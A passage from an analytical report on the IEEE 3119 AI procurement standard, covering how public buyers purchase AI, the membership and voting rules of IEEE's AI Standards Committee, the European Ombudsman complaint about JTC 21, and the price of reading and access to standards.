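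Some buyers have chosen simpler material. The City of Aurora, in the US, plans a short checklist that staff will attach to requests for proposals and contract templates. *AI Roadmap*, the city's three-year plan, states that this is "not about creating an entirely new procurement system" and does not mention IEEE (Karumuri, 2025). Alabama OIT, the state's technology office, lists NIST's framework among those the state has adopted. Georgia has its own guidelines for preparing and evaluating requests for AI proposals, *GS-25-002 Procurement of AI Tools Guidelines for Responsible Use* (Georgia Technology Authority, 2025). They took effect less than six weeks after IEEE 3119 appeared, so Georgia had little time to draw on the finished text.

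### The tools buyers already have

The closest rival to IEEE 3119 in US local government is the GovAI Coalition's AI FactSheet, a set of 23 open questions for vendors. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 300 public bodies use it. The study analysed 39 completed FactSheets and drew on interviews with 19 vendors and public employees. It found that governments wanted the answers to check products and assess risks, while vendors often treated the form as marketing or as a low-risk obligation. The answers often lacked the detail on design, testing and governance that a buyer needs.

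The same risk applies to IEEE 3119, because a scoring rubric does not help much if the buyer scores only what vendors choose to write. The separate evaluation of the product is an advantage over a questionnaire if the buyer has the access and skill to test the product.

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget issued a binding memorandum on how US federal agencies buy AI. Agencies had 180 days to comply before it governed all their future contracts, according to IAPP's *How the U.S. DOJ has revamped its AI procurement process*. Its requirements include guarding against dependence on one vendor and stopping contractors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA) and NIST announced joint work on ways to test AI before federal agencies use it. Cities do not have to follow the memorandum, but they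 could borrow its contract terms and perhaps use the tests.

European buyers can use the EU's model contractual clauses for AI, which a group of procurement specialists prepared with the Commission's support and updated in March 2025. One version is for high-risk systems and closely follows the AI Act's requirements, and a lighter version is for other AI. The clauses are voluntary, but a buyer that attaches them to its contract binds the supplier to duties on matters such as risk management, data and human oversight. They could complement IEEE 3119, which covers the whole purchase, by providing text for the negotiation stage.

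The EU clauses grew out of contract terms developed by the City of Amsterdam. *AI Procurement* (Miller and Waters, 2023), a contracting guide separate from the standard, also draws largely on Amsterdam's work. A contract with similar wording is therefore weak evidence that the buyer used IEEE 3119.

The EU has a procedure for identifying technical specifications from bodies such as IEEE that tenders can then refer to. Its main purpose is to help computer systems work together. The Commission considers, for example, whether the market has accepted the specification and whether an open, non-profit organisation developed it. IEEE 3119 is a poor candidate because it describes how the buyer should behave rather than what the supplier must deliver, which is what a tender describes.

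Some of the AI Standards Committee's own documents, such as IEEE 2945 on face recognition, would fit a tender better. The four searches covered only IEEE 3119, so it is unknown whether any public buyer has required one of these documents. It is also unclear whether the federal memorandum, the EU clauses or the Commission's identified specifications refer to any IEEE AI standard. Finding out would require checking their full texts and annexes.

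Buyers may soon have less choice about using such tools. In *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells reports a May 2025 finding that states are moving beyond voluntary guidance on buying AI. A new rule could require IEEE 3119, but a government could equally write its own process into the rule, as Canada did with its impact assessment.

### Small teams and informal purchases

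Many AI purchases never go through the stages that IEEE 3119 covers. In the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied, employees could often buy cheap tools with a government payment card, without a competition or a negotiated contract. One technology leader said his department had little control over purchases below a certain price and might not learn of them until later. Another city ran a generative AI pilot that cost five dollars. These tools can still expose residents' data, but the standard does not cover them because there is no formal contract.

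"Piggyback" purchases, in which a city joins another government's existing contract with a vendor, often without renegotiating the terms, cause a different difficulty. There is a formal contract, as IEEE 3119 presupposes, but the city joins after the solicitation and negotiation are over. It can still define its problem and monitor the results, with whatever rights the first government obtained.

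The process suits large purchases better than small ones because of the staff time it takes. If following it took 100 hours at $60 an hour, it would cost $6,000. That is 0.6% of $1 million, the approximate median value that the Federation of American Scientists calculated in a dataset of more than 600 US state contracts, but 20 times the price of a $300 subscription. The 100 hours is an assumption and may be far too low, since IEEE has not published a trial that measured the time required.

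Small buyers also have less power over vendors. Cities in the study had to sign contracts before they could use systems that vendors kept behind a paywall, and several employees regretted the terms after problems appeared. IEEE 3119 sensibly puts product evaluation before negotiation, but a small town may not be able to persuade a large vendor to allow a proper test. The study probably understates these difficulties, because its sample leaned towards large cities. It also predates the standard, so it can show only how well the standard's process matches existing practice.

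The standard looks most promising for states, large cities and purchasing cooperatives. A cooperative could go through all six processes once and negotiate a contract that dozens of towns then join. Piggybacking would then spread good terms instead of bad ones, although each town would still need to check the tool against its own needs.

Smaller buyers are more likely to use a template or two. Most of the cities planned to use the GovAI Coalition's material selectively like this. A town that uses only IEEE 3119's risk register would not conform to the standard, and might never cite it, but could still make a better purchase.

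Three of the cities had set up an AI review outside the formal purchasing system for free and cheap tools. An employee who wants a tool fills in a form, and technology staff assess the risks, whatever the price. AI added in an update to software the city already owns is harder to detect because there is no new purchase. Aurora plans to review existing agreements for such additions. IEEE 3119's monitoring process could also help, but only if the original contract requires the vendor to report added AI.

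## Who drafts the standards and who can read them

Companies have good reasons to help write AI standards. They know how the systems work, they will have to follow the standards, and they avoid the cost of changing their products if a standard already matches them. Large employers can also pay someone to spend years in meetings, which most charities cannot. Critics of AI standard-setting conclude that industry writes its own rules. This looks right for some of the AI Standards Committee's engineering standards, but much less clearly so for the committee as a whole.

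### The committee's roster

The IEEE Computer Society publishes the names and affiliations of the committee's members. In June 2026 the roster had 82 people, who fall roughly into these groups:

| Affiliation | People | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies, including small consultancies | 26 | Alibaba, Huawei, Lenovo, NVIDIA, Lockheed Martin |
| Universities | 26 | Arizona State, Bath, Sichuan |
| "Self" | 14 | – |
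| Public bodies and research institutes | 8 | City of Toronto, UK National Physical Laboratory, MITRE |
| Other non-profits | 4 | European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, Educational Testing Service |
| Blank or unclear | 4 | "CoDallas, TX", which may mean the City of Dallas |

Companies supply just under a third of the committee's members. The committee approves new projects by simple majority, so if every member voted, the company members would need 16 others to vote with them to approve a project.

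The "Self" entries make this less certain, because a person who works for a technology company, or advises several, may join in a personal capacity. If all 14 "Self" entries and the four blank or unclear ones belonged with the companies, the companies' share would rise from 32% to 54%. That is an extreme assumption, but the roster alone is not enough to rule it out. One of the three officers, the secretary, Randy Soper, gives "Self". The chair, Richard Tong, comes from Carnegie Learning, an education software company, and the vice-chair, Jeanine DeFalco, from the University of New Haven.

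The roster lists no one from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI or Anthropic, the companies that critics of "Big Tech" usually have in mind. Twelve of the 26 company members come from Chinese firms, including three from Alibaba and two each from Huawei and Lenovo. Adding members from Chinese universities and research institutes brings the total to 18, or 22% of the committee. This fits the Chinese government's aim of taking part in more international standards, although the roster does not show that the government directs any of these members.

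Only 14 entries clearly state a country: three each for Colombia and the UK, two each for the US and China, and one each for Australia, Japan, Pakistan and Sweden. Most of the rest are easy to place from the employer's name, but the "Self" entries are not.

Civil society is poorly represented on the roster. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which works on civic freedoms, is the only organisation listed that clearly specialises in rights, and there are no trade unions or consumer associations.

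### Who leads the working groups

A balanced committee could still oversee a working group in which one company does most of the drafting.

IEEE 2830 is probably the clearest case of a company leading a standard's development. It covers machine learning that uses data from several organisations inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that hides the data from the machine's other software. According to the Chinese business outlet TMTPost, the financial technology company Ant Group proposed the project and chaired the working group. Ant could therefore shape the scope and the first draft, and rivals who joined later would have had to argue for changes. Establishing whether the final text favours Ant's technology would require comparing it with Ant's products and with other participants' comments.

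The federated learning standard, IEEE 3652.1, has a similar history. IEEE SA (2021) names Qiang Yang as chair of the group that developed it. Yang was then both a university professor and chief AI officer of WeBank, a Chinese online bank that was developing its own federated learning software. A count by affiliation would have to class Yang as either industry or academic.

A later project, P3338, is more directly commercial. It covers how to measure what each participant's data contributes to a jointly trained model, and whether participants could trade such data. IEEE SA lists the chair as Chen Jianing, whom the committee's roster places under China Telecommunications Corporation. If three companies trained a fraud detector together and shared the income according to their contributions, a measure based on the number of records would favour the largest company, while one based on the improvement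 in accuracy might favour a small company with unusual data. A telecoms operator with hundreds of millions of customers could strongly prefer one measure over the other. The project started in December 2022 and was still a draft in 2026, so it is not yet known which method will be adopted.

In all three cases, a company or one of its employees took the initiative. This falls short of control, because other members can object and a finished draft needs 75% approval in a ballot. But it matters a lot when few others have the time or knowledge to write a competing text.

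### Votes for people and votes for companies

Under IEEE's individual method, members act for themselves, regardless of who employs them. Under the entity method, each organisation has one vote. Simpson, a GE engineer who chaired IEEE SA's Corporate Advisory Group, writes that IEEE SA created the entity method because industry wanted it.

Government agencies, universities, user groups and non-profits may also become entity members, according to IEEE SA, but they must pay annual dues to vote. IEEE SA's *The Entity Standards Development Process FAQs* says a working group may let outside experts, who cannot vote, attend up to three meetings per project.

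In an article about electrical power standards, the trade publication Electrical Supplier News argues that individual voting exists to protect the public, while entity voting promotes corporate interests. It says an individual project needs at least ten people to form a working group and ten to vote on the standard, while an entity project needs only three organisations to start and five to vote. With five voters, four approvals would pass the 75% threshold.

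The criticism is partly unfair. A company that sends ten engineers to an individual group could end up with ten sympathetic votes, but it would have only one in an entity group. Entity voting also makes it clear that a vote from Huawei represents Huawei's interests, whereas an engineer who votes as an individual may or may not follow the employer's wishes. The dues and the low minimum number of participants are the more serious problem, because a handful of firms in one industry can write a standard without anyone from outside that industry.

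The AI Standards Committee uses both methods. Of the first 38 projects in IEEE Computer Society's *Active PARs*, a list of the committee's current work, 23 are entity projects and 15 are individual ones. The entity projects include ones on language models for the power industry, cars and smart homes. Most of the projects closest to public policy use individual voting, including those on ethics oversight, safeguards against misuse and protecting children from abuse through generative AI. Exceptions include P3511, an entity project on managing the risks of generative AI. On the whole, though, organisations vote on the industrial standards, which regulators would have least reason to use.

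### IEEE's safeguards

IEEE responds to the charge of industry control mainly by saying that anyone can take part. The IEEE Computer Society's *How to Participate* lists the steps as creating an account, choosing the committee, indicating whether one wants to follow or participate, and declaring an affiliation. These steps are free, but following an email list does not by itself give someone influence over a draft.

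To keep ballot groups balanced, IEEE limits the share of members who can come from any one interest category, such as producers or users. Committees must watch for dominance by a single category, person or organisation and immediately report any suspicion of it to the secretary of the IEEE SA Standards Board. The rules allow corrective action if the suspicion proves right.

These categories suit some products better than others. For a network cable, producers and users have opposed interests, and together they represent most of the interests at stake. A bank that buys a credit-scoring model is also a "user", but the applicants it rejects are neither producers nor users. A balloting group could be evenly balanced between AI companies and their corporate customers and still include nobody who represents those applicants.

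Appeals do not fill this gap, since they concern only procedure. However, under IEEE SA's (2019) rules, each standard lists the members of its working group and ballot group, or the organisations for an entity standard. A regulator can therefore see who took part before deciding whether to rely on the standard, but only once it is finished.

### The complaint about the European standards

Much of the recent criticism concerns JTC 21, the committee writing the AI Act's harmonised standards, rather than IEEE. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that monitors lobbying, asked the European Commission in May 2025 for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of one of its working groups. In July it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It called AI standard-setting "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a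 few large companies" and wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, which would require affiliations and minutes to be published and consultants to name their clients.

In August 2025, the European Commission replied to the request for documents, saying it held none that showed the experts' affiliations. CEN and CENELEC's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. Commission officials attend JTC 21's meetings, so they may know affiliations that the Commission has no documents on. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct forbids participants who use information from a meeting to reveal who the other participants are, or who they work for, without prior consent.

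In its later reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission defended the committee's composition by citing an internal questionnaire, which found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The Commission did not say how many people answered. The independents may also include consultants with corporate clients, which was one of the issues raised in the complaint. Counted the same way, at least 52 of the 82 people on IEEE's roster, or 63%, would fall outside industry. A weakness of both majorities is that they depend on taking people who call themselves independent at their word.

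The Commission also argued that the conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups would exclude companies that make AI, and with them much of the expertise. This is a reasonable objection to banning people with conflicts, but not to publishing their affiliations. The Commission said only that someone would have to assess how publishing them would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model.

On 25 November the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). Anjinho accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of the standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society. But Anjinho encouraged the Commission to use its powers to make the standards bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions. In the headline announcing the decision two days later, the Ombudsman's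 office wrote that Anjinho had "asked" the Commission to enhance transparency, which is accurate but could give the impression that the complaint had succeeded.

The complaint about secrecy applies only weakly to IEEE, which publishes the committee's roster and names the participants in finished standards, but the one about undisclosed clients applies fully to the "Self" entries. The legal argument does not apply to IEEE because it depends on harmonised standards being part of EU law, and no IEEE standard has that status under the AI Act.

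JTC 21 has stronger safeguards than IEEE in two respects. Seven Commission officials follow its work as observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all its drafts and found several problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. No public authority routinely does this for IEEE. The EU also pays for critics to take part. It gives an average of €1.37 million a year to ANEC, which represents consumers, and €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation, for their work on standards of all kinds. A consumer group that wanted to vote in an IEEE entity project would normally have to pay the dues and provide the staff time itself.

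### Whether standards bodies should decide questions of rights

Another objection, which would apply even to a perfectly balanced and open committee, is that some of the choices in an AI standard are political. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for jobs, and 50 in the first group and 30 in the second are qualified. A tool that correctly identified every qualified person would select 50% of the first group and 30% of the second. It would fail a standard that requires equal selection rates but pass one that requires equal error rates. Engineers can calculate both rates, but they cannot determine from their technical expertise which kind of equality the law should protect, especially if past discrimination explains why fewer people in the second group are qualified.

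Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt (2024) argue in *Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default* that standards bodies lack the democratic legitimacy to answer such questions themselves, because technical discussions tend to exclude the public. They also argue that a standard containing only what everyone already agrees on leaves the hard choices to AI developers while giving a false sense of safety. They recommend standards that require testing, documentation and public reporting, so that people with the authority to make these choices have the information they need.

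The European Ombudsman wrote when opening the inquiry in 2025 that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. The Commission replies that elected lawmakers set the requirements and that standards only supply the details. The Commission also checks the standards, and the European Parliament and member states can formally object to a harmonised standard after the Commission has cited it. However, a reviewer may find it difficult to reject a fairness measure if the law never chose one.

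IEEE can reply more simply that its standards are voluntary, so a company that dislikes the approach to fairness in IEEE 3198 can ignore it. But if a city puts that standard into a contract, the contract also adopts the working group's choices, which the city council may never have discussed. The proposal from Laux and colleagues would help here too. A buyer can ask for several fairness measures and decide openly which differences it will accept.

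### Prices and free copies

Most people cannot take part in drafting the standards but may still want to read them. An electronic copy of IEEE SA's 69-page guide to federated learning, IEEE 3652.1, costs $97 from the reseller Nimonik, and a shipped copy costs $119. At $97 each, the committee's 28 published documents would cost about $2,700.

This is a trivial sum for Huawei, and many university researchers can read IEEE standards through a library subscription. It is a bigger obstacle for a journalist or a small charity that wants to check one clause, and perhaps for a town deciding which of several standards to use. Nobody can tell whether a standard is any good from its title and a one-paragraph summary, so these readers have to pay before they can judge it.

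IEEE gives away some AI standards through its GET programme for AI ethics and governance, which opened in 2023 with standards from the 7000 series, such as IEEE 7000 on ethical design and IEEE 7001 on transparency. Committees other than the AI Standards Committee sponsored all of this first group. IEEE can add to the list, so it is worth checking before paying for one of that committee's documents. The choice of subjects is sensible, since the public has more reason to read about ethics and governance than about database benchmarks. By the same reasoning, IEEE 2863 on organisational governance and the AI Standards Committee's fairness tests would be good candidates.

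### What the courts have opened

Courts in the EU and the US have considered whether people should have to pay to read standards that form part of the law. Public.Resource.Org, a US non-profit that puts legal documents online, was a party in both cases.

Public.Resource.Org and an Irish group, Right to Know, asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three of them on toy safety. The Commission refused. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure, because harmonised standards have legal effects and people must be able to find out what the law is.

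The Commission reads this judgment as applying to a standard only once the Official Journal has cited it. EN 18286, on quality management, was cited in October 2026, so the judgment should now cover it. On the Commission's reading, drafts, minutes and lists of participants remain closed. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* notes that the Court did not settle that last point.

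In the American case, three standards organisations sued Public.Resource.Org for copyright infringement because it had posted their standards online. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that posting standards free of charge was fair use if the law had incorporated them. The lower court had allowed the group to post 184 standards on this ground, but not 32 others that differed substantially from the versions in the law. The ruling protects a non-profit that posts a standard, but does not require publishers to provide free copies.

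Neither decision helps someone who wants to read a standard that no law cites, as seems to be the case for most of the AI Standards Committee's standards. Both courts relied on the public's interest in knowing the law, and a voluntary standard is not law. If European drafters took text from an IEEE standard and the Commission cited the result, people could request the European version, but IEEE would still sell the original.

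Neither ruling clearly covers a standard that binds someone only through a contract. If a city required a supplier to meet IEEE 2945 on face recognition, residents might have to pay to read the city's requirements for the cameras in their streets.

### The case for charging

Standards cost money to produce even though volunteers write them. IEEE SA employs staff who support the working groups, run the ballots, edit the texts and keep the records needed for appeals. Sales of the standards help pay for this work. CEN and CENELEC also rely on sales, which is why the European Commission worries about their business model.

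If IEEE stopped charging readers, the most likely source of replacement money would be the organisations that take part. Higher dues would keep out more charities and small firms. Making the standards free to read could therefore worsen the other problem critics raise, because large companies that paid for free access could gain more influence over the drafting.

This is a reason to be careful about who pays, but a weak reason to charge for every standard. IEEE already makes its 802 networking standards, including Wi-Fi, free six months after publication, with support from sponsors and the committee that writes them. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's basic protocols, has always published its standards for free. Public authorities could also pay. A government that wants to require an IEEE standard could negotiate free reading access, and would be in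 a better position to negotiate before the requirement takes effect than after.
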